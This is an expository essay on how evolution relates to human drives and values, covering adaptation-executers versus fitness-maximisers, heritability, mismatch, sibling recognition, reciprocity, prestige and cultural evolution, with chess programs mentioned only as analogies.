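# Evolution and human values: why evolved drives such as sex and reproduction are not shared by everyone

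## What does it mean to say that evolution explains a value?

Since Darwin, biologists and psychologists have tried to explain human motivation by natural selection, the process in which inherited traits spread through a population because the individuals who carry them leave more offspring. Hunger, fear, sexual desire and attachment to one's children all fit this explanation, since people who lacked them in the past would probably have left few descendants. It is harder to explain why many people do not want children, why some feel no sexual attraction to anyone, and why hardly anybody tries to leave as many copies of their genes as possible.

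A woman of thirty-five may enjoy sex with her partner, use contraception and never have wanted a child, even though every one of her ancestors reproduced. Her not wanting children is compatible with the evolutionary explanation and doesn't imply that something has gone wrong in her. Her ancestors' behaviour would imply that she wants children only if they had children because they wanted them, and if that wish passed to all their descendants. The first premise is doubtful, because before reliable contraception a couple who wanted sex would usually have children whether they wished for them or not. The second is false of most traits, because each parent passes on only half of his or her genes, in a new combination and with a few new mutations, and each child grows up in different surroundings.

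Her ancestry also cannot explain what is particular to her. If she has a sister with four children, both women have the same ancestors, so ancestry does not account for the difference between them. Ten generations back, a tree of her ancestors has 1,024 places, all filled by people who had at least one child. Their childless brothers and sisters are not included, so the tree does not show how common childlessness used to be.

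### Selection, fitness and kin

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990), a founding paper of evolutionary psychology, reduces natural selection to four conditions: organisms reproduce, offspring inherit their parents' design, designs vary, and some designs lead to more reproduction than others. Wherever these conditions hold, the more successful designs become more common over the generations.

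An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in ancestral conditions, so a couple who have nine children by luck have not shown that anything about them is an adaptation. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, insists on this causal condition and illustrates it with his own hypothesis that men evolved a preference for physical signs of youth and fertility in women. For the hypothesis to be true, ancestral men must have differed in this preference for partly genetic reasons, and those who had it must have left more offspring on average because they had it. Men with the preference need not have more children today. Symons notes that the human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone now. By the same reasoning, the woman's enjoyment of sex can be an adaptation even though it produces no children in her life.

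Fitness is the expected genetic contribution an organism makes to later generations, relative to others in the population. Because the contribution is an expected one, luck does not affect it. If a rockfall kills a man at twenty and his identical twin goes on to have five children, biologists who use the word in this sense would not say that the twins differed in fitness, because fitness depends on what an organism's design would produce on average. The number of children one person has is at best weak evidence of that person's fitness.

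Children are also not the only route by which genes reach the next generation, since relatives carry copies of the same genes. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton widened the concept to inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effects on relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. His rule for when selection favours costly help is

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B the benefit to the recipient (both in expected offspring) and r their relatedness, roughly the chance that the two share a given gene through recent common descent. Full siblings have an r of 1/2 and first cousins an r of 1/8. Suppose that a woman gives up one child she would otherwise have had, and that her help lets her sister raise three more than she could have raised alone. Then rB is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and a gene that disposes women to help in this way will spread.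 If she gives the same help to a cousin, rB is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and the gene will become rarer. Nobody has to do this sum for the result to hold. Affection that happens to be stronger towards close kin would be enough, and organisms in general carry out evolved dispositions without aiming at fitness.

### Why a desire exists and how it works

Much confusion about evolution and motivation comes from giving one kind of explanation where another is needed. The standard remedy is to distinguish proximate from ultimate causes, as the zoologist Mayr (1961) did in *Cause and Effect in Biology*. He asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had begun flying south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the shortening days, which had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air that then passed over. The ultimate causes were that warblers, which eat insects, would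 starve in a New Hampshire winter, and that selection over thousands of generations had given them a genetic constitution that makes them respond to such cues. Mayr thought that a full understanding requires both kinds of cause, and that many heated disputes in biology arose because one side was considering proximate causes and the other ultimate causes.

Behavioural scientists now mostly define the distinction a little differently. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011) defines an ultimate explanation as the reason why a behaviour exists, and a proximate explanation as a description of how it works. The ultimate explanation of sexual desire is that, among ancestors who reproduced by mating, those moved by desire to mate left more offspring than those who were not. The proximate explanation, which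 is still incomplete, includes sex hormones, the brain's response to a face or a touch, memory, mood, and what a person has learned to find attractive.

The biologist Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, would drop the phrase "ultimate cause" because it conflates two contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and another between mechanism and adaptive function. The Dutch ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen had already separated these in 1963, when he listed four questions to ask about any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual's lifetime, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it arose in the history of the species. For sexual desire, the mechanism includes hormones and cues, the development includes puberty and experience, the contribution is mating, and the history goes back to animals that lived long before humans.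 Haig has a point about the ambiguity, but people still use the phrase because it is handy, and it does little harm as long as "ultimate" refers to the reason selection favoured a trait in the past.

On this reading, there is no contradiction in the woman's case. Contraception removes one of the usual consequences of desire but leaves its mechanism unchanged. Mayr attributed purposes only to individuals, whose behaviour runs on an inherited programme that learning can modify, and not to natural selection. The woman has purposes when she has sex with her partner, but pregnancy is not one of them, so she is not defeating the purpose of sex by using contraception. Past pregnancies explain why she has the desire, but they do not make pregnancy a goal for her or anyone else.

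### Drives, desires and values

So far "motivation" has covered drives, desires and values, which can differ within one person. A drive is a recurring motivation, such as hunger or sexual desire in general, that pushes towards certain kinds of behaviour. A desire has a specific object, such as this meal, an evening with this partner, or a baby. A value is something a person considers worth pursuing or respecting, on reflection as well as on impulse. The woman has a sexual drive and frequent desires that come from it, but she has no desire for a child and may value her freedom or her work. A celibate priest may have the same drive and many of the same desires but believe, on reflection, that he ought not to act on them, and this is a real value even though it opposes his drive.

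Evolutionary accounts usually concern drives and the preferences that steer them. Symons's hypothesis is about what attracts men, other things being equal. It does not address whether a man will think attraction is a good reason to marry, and two men with identical preferences might disagree completely about that.

Selection can also shape values indirectly, through learning. Mayr compared two young birds. A cowbird hatches in the nest of another species but, once independent, seeks out other cowbirds without ever having seen one. A gosling follows the first moving object it meets after hatching and treats it as its parent. The cowbird's genetic programme specifies the object, whereas the gosling's specifies only a readiness to become attached to one. Human values seem more like the gosling's attachment, because people have a capacity to take on values and acquire particular ones from those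 around them. The comparison is loose, since a gosling, unlike a person, cannot reconsider what it has become attached to.

The claim that evolution explains a value is incomplete, because it can mean different things. It may mean that selection favoured a drive that people endorse on reflection, as when parents love their children and also think it right to care for them. It may mean only that selection favoured the general capacity to acquire values, in which case history and upbringing would determine the content of each value. Both of these claims are about what people share. A third possible meaning is that people hold different values partly because they carry different genes, and the evidence for that comes from studies of heritability.

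### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences. Statisticians calculate it by dividing the genetic variance by the total variance, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For most of the past century, researchers estimated heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins share virtually all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, but both kinds usually share a home. If identical twins resemble each other much more than fraternal twins do, the extra resemblance is evidence of genetic influence.

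The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives a hypothetical example in which the correlation in height is 0.95 between identical twins and 0.55 between fraternal twins. The gap of 0.40 reflects half of the genetic contribution, because fraternal twins already share the other half, so heritability is 2 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.8. The shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.55 − 0.95 = 0.15 of the variation in height, and the remaining 0.05 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ, including separate experiences. Breeders also use heritability to predict the effect of selection, since the change in the next generation equals heritability times the advantage of the selected parents. If only people whose height averaged 5 centimetres above the mean had children, a heritability of 0.8 would make those children about 4 centimetres taller on average than the previous generation,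 other things being equal, while a heritability of zero would produce no change.

The calculation assumes that genetic effects simply add up and that home life is no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal ones. If parents treat identical twins more similarly, and this affects the trait, the formula counts some of the effect of upbringing as genetic.

A newer method, the genome-wide association study, looks at DNA directly. Researchers read hundreds of thousands or millions of points at which people's DNA commonly differs, and test each for a statistical association with the trait. Single variants have very little effect on behaviour. Twin studies put the heritability of cognitive ability at roughly 50 per cent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas one associated variant typically explains less than 0.04 per cent of the variance. Such traits are polygenic,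 meaning that many variants influence them. Researchers can add up the estimated effects of a person's variants to get a polygenic score. They can also test whether unrelated people who are slightly more alike across all the measured variants are also more alike in the trait. For behavioural traits, this second method consistently gives lower heritabilities than twin studies do, and nobody has fully explained the gap. A variant associated with a trait also may not cause it. The variant may merely sit near one that does, or it may be common in a group whose shared way of life affects the trait.

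Even a perfect estimate of heritability could be misread in two ways. One is to assume that a heritable trait is fixed. Macmillan's *Limitations of heritability*, a table in a genetics textbook, states that the environment can influence a trait even when its heritability is high. Average height rose in many countries during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause, while differences in height within each generation remained highly heritable. Genes may also work through the environment. In an example from the economist William Dickens and the political scientist James Flynn, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tall and athletic children get more basketball practice, so identical twins end up similarly good at the game even if they grow up apart. A twin study would therefore find that basketball skill is highly heritable, even though it depends heavily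 on coaching.

Conversely, a trait that all humans share need not be highly heritable. The classic example is having two arms, which the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer uses in a piece for Cambridge University Press. Genes direct the growth of arms, but almost everyone has the same genes for it, and most people with fewer than two arms lost one in an accident or through some disturbance before birth. Genetic differences explain almost none of the variation, so heritability is close to zero. Selection tends to produce this result because, as Symons points out, consistent selection for a trait uses up the genetic variation in it. Once every member of the population carries the same gene, that gene can't make them differ.

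Yet Turkheimer also holds that every human behavioural difference that can be measured reliably is heritable to some degree, which he calls the first law of behaviour genetics. The two observations are compatible if selection has made the main mechanisms behind a drive nearly universal while many small genetic differences still affect its strength. Finding that the wish for children is somewhat heritable would therefore be unsurprising, and would not by itself show that selection had favoured the wish.

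### Typical of a species, or present in every member

As Mayr remarked, "ice floats on water" is true of any piece of ice. "Humans feel sexual desire" has the same form, but individual organisms are unique, and most generalisations about people's attributes and behaviour, including this one, hold only statistically. Similarly, one can predict that slightly more than 500 of the next 1,000 newborns will be boys, but not the sex of a particular unborn child.

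A trait can be an adaptation, and typical of the species, and still be missing in some members, because genes produce traits only through development, which needs the right conditions. Symons cites a proposal by the biologist Margie Profet that nausea in early pregnancy is an adaptation that steers women away from foods toxic to the embryo. There were reports of cultures without this nausea, nearly all with maize-based diets, and the suggested reason was that a shortage of the vitamin niacin keeps the response from developing. The proposal was tentative, and whether pregnancy sickness is universal was unsettled, but a few societies without it would not refute the proposal. Similarly, if selection has made a wish for children typical of humans, the woman of thirty-five is an exception to a statistical generalisation, and her case leaves open whether the cause was her genes, her upbringing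 or her own reflection on how she wanted to live.

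## Why did selection produce separate drives and not a wish for descendants?

People have hunger, sexual desire, fear, affection and many other motives, and hardly any of them concerns the number of their descendants. A wish for as many descendants as possible may seem more useful, because a person who had it would eat, court and look after children whenever this led to more descendants, and would stop when it didn't. Evolutionary psychologists explain the separate drives by how little an animal can know about its own fitness when it acts.

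### Drives respond to cues

In *From Evolution to Behavior*, Cosmides and Tooby (1987) argue that selection can change behaviour only by changing the mechanisms that produce it. They compare this with digestion. Mechanisms in the brain produce behaviour by working on information, much as the teeth, stomach and gut digest food. Selection can therefore favour only mechanisms that use information the animal can get.

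When an animal has to decide what to do, it cannot perceive how each act would affect its fitness. Suppose a ten-year-old girl finds some berries. If eating them makes any difference to how many grandchildren she has, nobody could detect it for decades. She can only go by something she can perceive, such as a sweet taste, that usually went with nourishment in her ancestors' surroundings. Tooby and Cosmides call such a sign a cue. Darkness is another cue. An animal cannot perceive that it would notice an ambush too late, but it can perceive that night has fallen, and for its ancestors the two went together. Some cues are less direct. A rat will eat an unfamiliar food if it has smelled that food on another rat's mouth, but not if it has smelled it elsewhere on the other rat's body.

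The same limit applies to the male preference for youth that Symons proposed. Men cannot see age directly, so selection can only have favoured attraction to features that were correlated with age over a long period, perhaps skin texture or facial proportions.

Learning from the final result would not help much either. A woman with four grown children can't tell from that total which of her choices were good, because thousands of them contributed to it, along with a good deal of luck. Some mistakes also leave no second chance. Cosmides and Tooby therefore think that an animal relying on trial and error for things like mating or avoiding predators would lose out to one with more specialised mechanisms.

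Selection produced several drives because there were several kinds of problem to solve. A taste for sweetness helps people choose what to eat, but not whom to trust or which child to protect. Each problem has its own cues, and a mechanism that responds well to one set may be useless for another. A specialised drive can still produce flexible behaviour. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* typically begins life as a female and becomes male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. This simple rule is enough to fit the fish's sex to its circumstances, and the fish needs no idea of how many offspring it will have.

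Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argued that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation-executer runs evolved mechanisms without aiming at fitness itself. In their example, a woman called Susan salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt increases her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how it met the body's need for salt when salt was hard to find.

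### Could fitness be a goal at all?

The argument so far is that selection was unlikely to produce a wish to maximise fitness. Tooby and Cosmides also make the stronger claim that goals like "maximize your fitness" or "have as many offspring as possible" are probably impossible to build into any system that processes information.

They argue that a decision rule connects a cue with an act and works only if the surroundings have a matching structure. "Eat what is sweet" is a good rule where sweet things are nourishing, but a bad one where they are poisonous. A rule for maximising fitness in all possible environments would have to work in both. But across all possible environments, any cue could go with any outcome equally often, so no cue would carry information. A rule without information can only produce random acts, which do not maximise fitness in any environment. A capacity to learn doesn't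 solve the problem, because a learner also needs cues to distinguish success from failure.

This argument is sound against a device that works everywhere, but no animal needs one. Human environments have had a lot in common, including that food keeps people alive and sex leads to children. A creature with good general learning abilities could discover such facts and use them to pursue a goal. People can also adopt the goal that the argument is supposed to rule out. Anyone who understands where babies come from can decide to have as many as possible, though they may carry out the plan badly.

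Symons compares the rule "maximise the number of offspring you rear" to a chess program that contains only the instruction "win". Such a program could not choose a move. Since 2017, however, programs have learned to play extremely well from the rules of chess and the results of their own games, so a bare goal can be enough if a system also has a powerful way of learning. Those programs learned from millions of games, each with a clear result, whereas a person has only one life and dies before the count of descendants is complete.

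The claim that selection could not have produced a wish for descendants is therefore too strong, but separate drives were easier to improve. A wish for descendants would have been of little use to an ancestor who did not know what produced them, and it would have taken a great deal of knowledge and foresight for it to work as well as a plain desire for food or sex. Selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, and a slightly better-tuned appetite was useful at once.

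Tooby and Cosmides accept that people evolved an ability to plan and to improvise ways of reaching goals they have never reached before, but they deny that fitness is one of those goals. They cite the anthropologist William Irons, who wrote in 1983 that evolution had produced conscious striving for intermediate goals, such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction. A baby could be such a goal, since people can see and hold one, so the argument from cues leaves open whether people evolved a specific wish for children.

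### When cues and fitness come apart

A mechanism that relies on a cue can go wrong when the cue no longer correlates with fitness. Mismatch is the usual name for a difference between ancestral and present conditions that makes an adaptation misfire. Tooby and Cosmides describe such a change as an environmental mutation. Each generation inherits its genes and usually the regular features of its surroundings, and a change in either can disrupt a mechanism that depends on both.

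Tooby and Cosmides define "ancestral conditions" as a statistical summary of the conditions that affected an adaptation while it was evolving, with each condition weighted by how common it was and how much it mattered to fitness. The term does not refer to a particular place, such as the African savannah, and the summary differs from one adaptation to another. For example, a modern city is very different from the ancestral conditions for appetite but hardly different from those for seeing objects in three dimensions.

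Taste has become the standard illustration, partly through Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which explained the distinction to general readers. When calories were scarce, a liking for sugar and fat led people to valuable food. In a town full of cheap chocolate, the same liking makes people overeat. According to the LessWrong entry *Adaptation Executors*, if taste tracked fitness, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant, but this doesn't happen. Taste can adjust somewhat, since people who are badly short of salt may crave it, but that response also fits a shortage that was common in the past.

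People who live by foraging appear to have the same tastes. *Why do Big Macs taste so good?* reports that an anthropologist who had lived with the Ache, a South American people still hunting and gathering when research on them began, was asked whether they would enjoy a Big Mac. He answered that they would love one and would kill for it. This is an expert's untested opinion, but Symons has a better-documented case. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to find wives. The drugs act on brain mechanisms that evolved for other purposes,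 and the smokers' efforts to get them did not benefit their health or, probably, their reproductive success.

It is easier to propose mismatch as the explanation for a behaviour than to demonstrate it. Researchers need to identify the mechanism behind the behaviour and the cue it uses, and then show that the cue no longer reliably indicates what it once did. They have done this most fully for aversion to sex with siblings.

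### How people recognise a sibling

Children of close relatives are more likely to have genetic disorders. Many people carry a harmful gene variant that has no effect as long as their other copy of the gene works. Siblings have often inherited the same variant from a parent, so their children are more likely to get two harmful copies. Selection should therefore favour avoiding siblings as sexual partners. Hamilton's rule gives a second reason to recognise siblings, since a tendency to help relatives spreads only if the help goes to actual relatives. Because people can't perceive shared genes, Cosmides and Tooby infer that they must rely on cues to kinship.

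In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck suggested that children who grow up closely together come to feel no sexual interest in each other. In ancestral groups such children were mostly siblings, so growing up together would have been a good cue to kinship. Testing the idea requires unrelated people who grew up together, because ordinary siblings have also been told that incest is wrong, and the effect of that teaching can't be separated from the effect of living together.

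The American anthropologist Arthur Wolf found such people in northern Taiwan. Until the first half of the twentieth century, some families there adopted a small girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. In the more prestigious form of marriage, the bride joined her husband's household as a young adult. Wolf used household registers from the Japanese colonial period to reconstruct the histories of more than 14,000 women. Couples who had grown up together had almost 40 per cent fewer children than couples who had met as adults, and divorced about three times as often. Poverty, or resentment among girls whose parents had given them away, could explain part of the difference, but neither readily explains why the effect was strongest when the girl had arrived before the age of about three.

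In the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, unrelated children of both sexes used to sleep, eat and play in small groups from infancy. Nobody forbade them to marry later. The researcher Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised in kibbutzim and found only fourteen between members of the same group, none of whom had spent the whole of their first six years together. This evidence is weaker than Wolf's because the groups were so small that chance alone would produce few marriages within them, and because most young people met many potential partners during military service. When the sociologists Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed sixty adults from kibbutzim for a study published in 2009, few recalled any aversion to their companions and some had felt attracted to them. The scarcity of marriages may reflect indifference, or a sense that marrying would be awkward, more often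 than disgust.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, looked for the cues in ordinary families. They asked about 600 people how long they had lived with each sibling in childhood, how many favours they did for that sibling, whether they would donate a kidney, and how disgusting they found the thought of sex with him or her. An older child can see the mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence of kinship, but a younger child has to rely on something else. Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, those who had lived with the sibling longer reported more help and more disgust. People who had seen it reported high levels of both, however long the two had lived together. Because the same cues predicted both generosity and disgust, the results suggest that both responses depend on a single estimate of kinship.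 However, the data are self-reports from one survey, and families that stay together longer may differ in other ways.

The Taiwanese marriages are the most direct evidence on whether selection produced separate drives or a wish for descendants. Growing up together seems to have reduced the couples' desire for each other, even though they knew they were not brother and sister and their families wanted grandchildren. If people simply pursued descendants, knowing they were unrelated should have prevented this. Tooby and Cosmides note that the rule can also fail in the opposite direction, because siblings who grow up apart lack the cue of a shared childhood and may be attracted to each other when they meet as adults.

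### The case for people as pursuers of reproductive success

Other evolutionary researchers thought this picture underestimated human flexibility. Behavioural ecologists study how animals adjust their behaviour to local conditions, and in the 1970s and 1980s several of them applied this approach to people. The biologist Austin Hughes argued in 1987 that people can read their social surroundings, work out with reasonable certainty which strategy will maximise their inclusive fitness, and adopt it. He also thought that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was methodologically weak. The zoologist Richard Alexander was more cautious. He granted in 1979 that culture does not precisely match what would best spread people's genes, but claimed that historically it had done so much more closely than anyone might have imagined. Paul Turke, an anthropologist, later proposed that consciousness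 evolved to help people choose strategies that maximise their fitness, by letting them imagine social situations before acting.

These writers predicted that, whatever people in a society strive for, those who get more of it should on average leave more offspring, and that customs such as marriage rules should change with circumstances in ways that favour reproduction. They did not generally claim that people consciously count their descendants. Symons observes that some of them vehemently denied it, arguing that people maximise fitness better if they are unaware of doing so.

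In societies without modern contraception, this prediction has often held. Irons found that richer families among the Yomut Turkmen, herders and farmers in Iran, had more children than poorer ones. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found that Kipsigis men in Kenya with more land had more wives and more children. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamo of the Amazon, men who had killed had more offspring than other men of similar age. Models that assume an animal does the best it can have also worked well for other species. One of them, the marginal value theorem, predicts that a forager will leave a patch of food once its rate of gain there falls to the average for the surroundings, and real foragers approximately do. For example, a bird that averages five berries a minute, counting its flights between bushes, should leave a bush when the yield drops to five a minute.

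Tooby and Cosmides accept such findings but think they need explaining. A bird that follows the theorem must somehow estimate the average yield, and the theorem does not specify how. Symons makes a similar complaint about Chagnon's study of the Yanomamo. Killers had more children, as one would expect if men copy successful men and seek whatever their culture admires, but Chagnon had assumed these motives from the start. If killers had turned out to have no more children than others, he would hardly have concluded that the motives do not exist. Symons considers it a tautology to say that people behave adaptively because they have some mechanism that makes them do so.

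The two approaches differ more sharply where conditions have changed. A researcher who expected present behaviour to maximise present fitness would have to look for the benefit that kibbutz children gained by avoiding one another. Tooby and Cosmides mockingly suggest that it may be easier to deceive a stranger. With enough ingenuity a researcher can always find such a benefit, but childhood association explains the avoidance without one. Modern family size is a harder case for Hughes and Turke, since people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could and, as Symons notes, know it. Tooby and Cosmides add the example of the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that for generations averaged more than ten children per family. Their neighbours could see how they did it and showed no wish to imitate them. The fall in birth rates has other possible explanations,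 including a trade-off between the number of children and what parents can do for each, but one would not expect people who were pursuing reproductive success to be indifferent to a known way of having more children.

Human population growth does not show that any particular drive still promotes reproduction. The population rose from about five million to about five billion in the ten thousand years before Tooby and Cosmides wrote, and they attribute this growth mainly, perhaps entirely, to better food production and public health. A few very successful activities could have outweighed the failures of many other mechanisms.

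On this evidence, the behavioural ecologists' assumption is a useful predictor as long as cues still correlate with fitness. The cue-based account explains why the assumption works then, and also accounts for the cases where it fails.

### Are executing and maximising really alternatives?

Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that an organism can both execute adaptations and maximise fitness. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only executed instructions, but its moves made sense because it was also a maximiser, choosing the moves it evaluated as best. On this view, an organism maximises its *expected* fitness, with expectations that come from its ancestors' experience. In new surroundings those expectations are wrong, but the organism is still a maximiser, just as a chess computer is when it overlooks something and loses.

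The objection is right that the two descriptions do not exclude each other. They correspond roughly to the proximate and the ultimate explanation of the same behaviour, and biologists lose nothing by modelling an animal as if it were maximising fitness. But Deep Blue actually calculated the value it maximised, and used it to compare moves. Nothing in a person seems to calculate fitness and compare actions by it. If "expected fitness" covers whatever an organism's inherited mechanisms lead it to do, then everybody maximises it, including someone whose smoking ruins his chances of marriage, and the description adds nothing to what we could already predict from the mechanisms.

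Another way to tell separate drives from a wish for descendants is to change what someone knows about the consequences of an act. Someone trying to have as many descendants as possible should act differently if they learn that an act won't produce any. Contraception provides this test, because the people who use it know that it prevents pregnancy.

In the United States, an estimated 85 of every 100 women who have regular sex without contraception become pregnant within a year. The figure is about 7 with the pill, allowing for occasional lapses, and about 0.8 with a copper coil, a device in the womb that releases no hormones. A couple who switch from no contraception to the coil therefore reduce their yearly chance of pregnancy to roughly a hundredth of what it was. There is no reason to expect their sexual desire to fall with it, because desire depends on other cues.

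A rough calculation shows how much the coil weakens the link between desire and fitness while it is in place. Suppose every act of sex carries the same small chance of pregnancy, although the chance actually depends on the day of the cycle. If a hundred acts over a year give an 85 per cent chance of pregnancy, fifty acts give 1 − √0.15, or about 61 per cent. Without contraception, a couple who have half as much sex because their desire is weaker therefore have a chance of pregnancy 24 percentage points lower. With the coil, the chances are 0.8 and about 0.4 per cent, a difference of less than half a percentage point.

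The couple chose the coil because it prevents pregnancy so well, and they still want sex. If they had sex in order to have descendants, learning how well the coil works would make them lose interest in sex or have the coil removed. If they later decide that they want a baby, they will have it taken out, but that decision will come from a different desire from their desire for sex.

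## Where do values other than sex and survival come from?

Couples who use contraception still want sex, which led to children in the past. The connection with reproduction is harder to see when someone repays a loan to a stranger, refuses to inform on a friend, or spends forty years learning the cello. Evolutionary researchers have proposed that some of these values helped our ancestors pass on their genes by benefiting their relatives, maintaining exchanges with partners, or raising their rank. They explain other values as side effects of useful traits, or as learned from other people. One value may have several of these origins.

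### Family, favours and reputation

Hamilton's rule states that selection can favour helping relatives even when it reduces the helper's own reproduction, and this is the usual explanation of devotion to one's family. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, extend the reasoning to morality as a whole. They argue that moral rules are evolved or invented solutions to problems of cooperation that recur wherever people live together, and that caring for kin solves one of these problems.

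However, loving one's relatives may differ from thinking one has duties to them. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in a comment on Curry and colleagues, describe a study in which people were more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet judged the two acts equally wrong. Kin selection could explain the greater willingness, since five siblings carry more of a person's genes than one sibling does, but it doesn't explain the moral judgement. Animals can sacrifice some kin for others without any rule against killing, as burying beetles do when they kill some of their own larvae and feed them to the rest.

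Help between unrelated people needs another explanation, which the biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1971. Suppose that each favour takes 1 from the giver and gives 3 to the receiver. Two people who keep exchanging favours each gain 2 per round. A cheat who accepts a favour and never returns it gains 3, but only once, because the partner then stops helping. If w is the chance that each round will be followed by another, honest partners can each expect 2/(1 − w) in total, which is more than 3 when w is above 1/3. In general, returning favours is better than cheating when w exceeds the giver's loss divided by the receiver's gain. Reputation extends this to people who may never meet again, since a third person who hears of the favour may help the giver. Gratitude, guilt about unreturned favours and anger at cheats would all help to keep such exchanges going.

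The psychologist Paul Bloom, also commenting on Curry and colleagues, raises what seems to be the most serious doubt. Rats and dogs respond differently to partners who cooperate and partners who don't, but presumably they have no notion of obligation. People like ice cream without thinking it virtuous, and the benefits of exchanging favours don't explain why they think cooperation is *right* instead of simply liking it too.

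A further problem is that people can disagree about what is fair. Curry and colleagues explain fairness as a way of dividing a disputed resource without a fight, which between equally strong rivals would mean equal shares. Smith and Kurzban cite an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other and then divided the earnings. Those who had done more work thought it fairer to pay in proportion to work, while those who had done less thought equal shares fairer. Each group preferred the division that paid them more, though both cared about fairness or at least appealed to it.

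### Status and prestige

Many animals settle conflicts by displaying their strength. The weaker one gives way, and both avoid injury. Curry and colleagues derive two opposite virtues from such contests, bravery in the strong and respect in those who defer. But people also defer to a surgeon or a cellist who could not beat them in a fight. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White called this kind of status prestige and distinguished it from dominance, which rests on force.

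One explanation starts from learning. Someone who wants to hunt well does better to copy the best hunter than a random one, and can gain access to him by offering respect, gifts or help. Once people treat the skilled this way, individuals benefit from being skilled and admired for it, so selection could favour a desire for both. This would explain why people value excellence, even in skills that provide no food. The economist Herbert Gintis suggests that prestige came to matter so much in humans because of lethal weapons. Once hunters had them, any man could kill any other who was asleep, so physical strength no longer secured power and leaders had to persuade.

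The prestige account predicts that people will seek admiration, but it does not predict what they will be admired for. A warrior may gain prestige by killing and a monk by celibacy. To explain the monk's values, one has to know his religion and its history, because a general wish for admiration explains little about them. The account also does not easily explain why some people keep practising an instrument that nobody will hear them play.

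### Side effects of other adaptations

A by-product is a trait that evolved because it comes with another trait that selection favoured, not because of its own effects. Bloom thinks much of sexual morality is a by-product of disgust. In his view, disgust evolved for other purposes, and people who feel it at someone else's sexual behaviour mistake the feeling for a perception that the behaviour is wrong. This would explain why people condemn acts that harm nobody and have no obvious bearing on cooperation.

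Curry and colleagues reply that people treat disgusting things as immoral only where avoiding them solves a shared problem, as with incest or the disposal of corpses. Rotten food is disgusting, but hardly anyone thinks eating it is immoral. They expect many sexual rules to turn out to be about cooperation, though they admit that nobody understands sexual morality well. Smith and Kurzban prefer a third explanation, self-interest. People who invest heavily in one relationship are more likely to oppose recreational drugs, perhaps because they associate drugs with promiscuity and promiscuity with rivals for their partner.

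The dispute shows how hard it is to establish that something is a by-product. Researchers need to identify the original adaptation and show that the value follows its cues, since the value may have a benefit they haven't thought of. For example, they might find that people condemn an act more strongly the more it disgusts them. Even then, the disgust might be a result of the condemnation.

### Values that spread by learning

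Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an ecologist, developed the best-known theory of cultural evolution in a 1985 book. People inherit genes only from their parents, but they can acquire customs and values from anyone. Because working everything out for themselves takes time and effort, they often copy the majority or whoever seems successful. A value can spread because many people or admired people hold it, or because groups that hold it outlast groups that do not. Even a value that lowers reproductive success can spread, since a teacher without children can pass on values to hundreds of pupils. Some researchers think this partly explains why families have become smaller.

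The theory may explain why people value honesty towards strangers, which they could come to practise because they believe that gods punish cheats. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of such beliefs in 15 cultures, reviews earlier research in which societies with punishing gods tended to be larger and more stratified. This may be because the belief helped large groups cooperate, but large societies may instead have produced the belief.

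Tooby and Cosmides (1989), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Generation of Culture, Part I*, doubt that cultural change resembles organic evolution closely enough for such models to explain much, though they call the results so far valuable. They prefer to study the mental mechanisms that produce and select what people learn. They argue that some of these mechanisms have specific content, so part of every culture comes from evolved psychology and does not have to be copied from other people. For example, the Taiwanese couples who had grown up together did not learn their lack of interest in each other from their neighbours, who expected them to marry.

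Both sides accept that a custom need not be adaptive today. Tooby and Cosmides point out that culture can change far faster than selection can correct its effects. But it can be hard to tell whether a given custom is harmful. Smith and Kurzban claim that the Indian norm against killing cows has let herds overgraze the land and has starved both people and cattle. The anthropologist Marvin Harris had argued the opposite in the 1960s, that living cattle were worth more to Indian farmers for ploughing, milk and dung than as meat.

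### Why a means is felt as an end

Someone who visits a sick friend is usually not thinking about repayment, let alone descendants. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why people now want, for their own sake, things that once served reproduction. Early brains could not foresee that eating an apple in autumn would help produce offspring the next summer, so natural selection made the apple itself rewarding.

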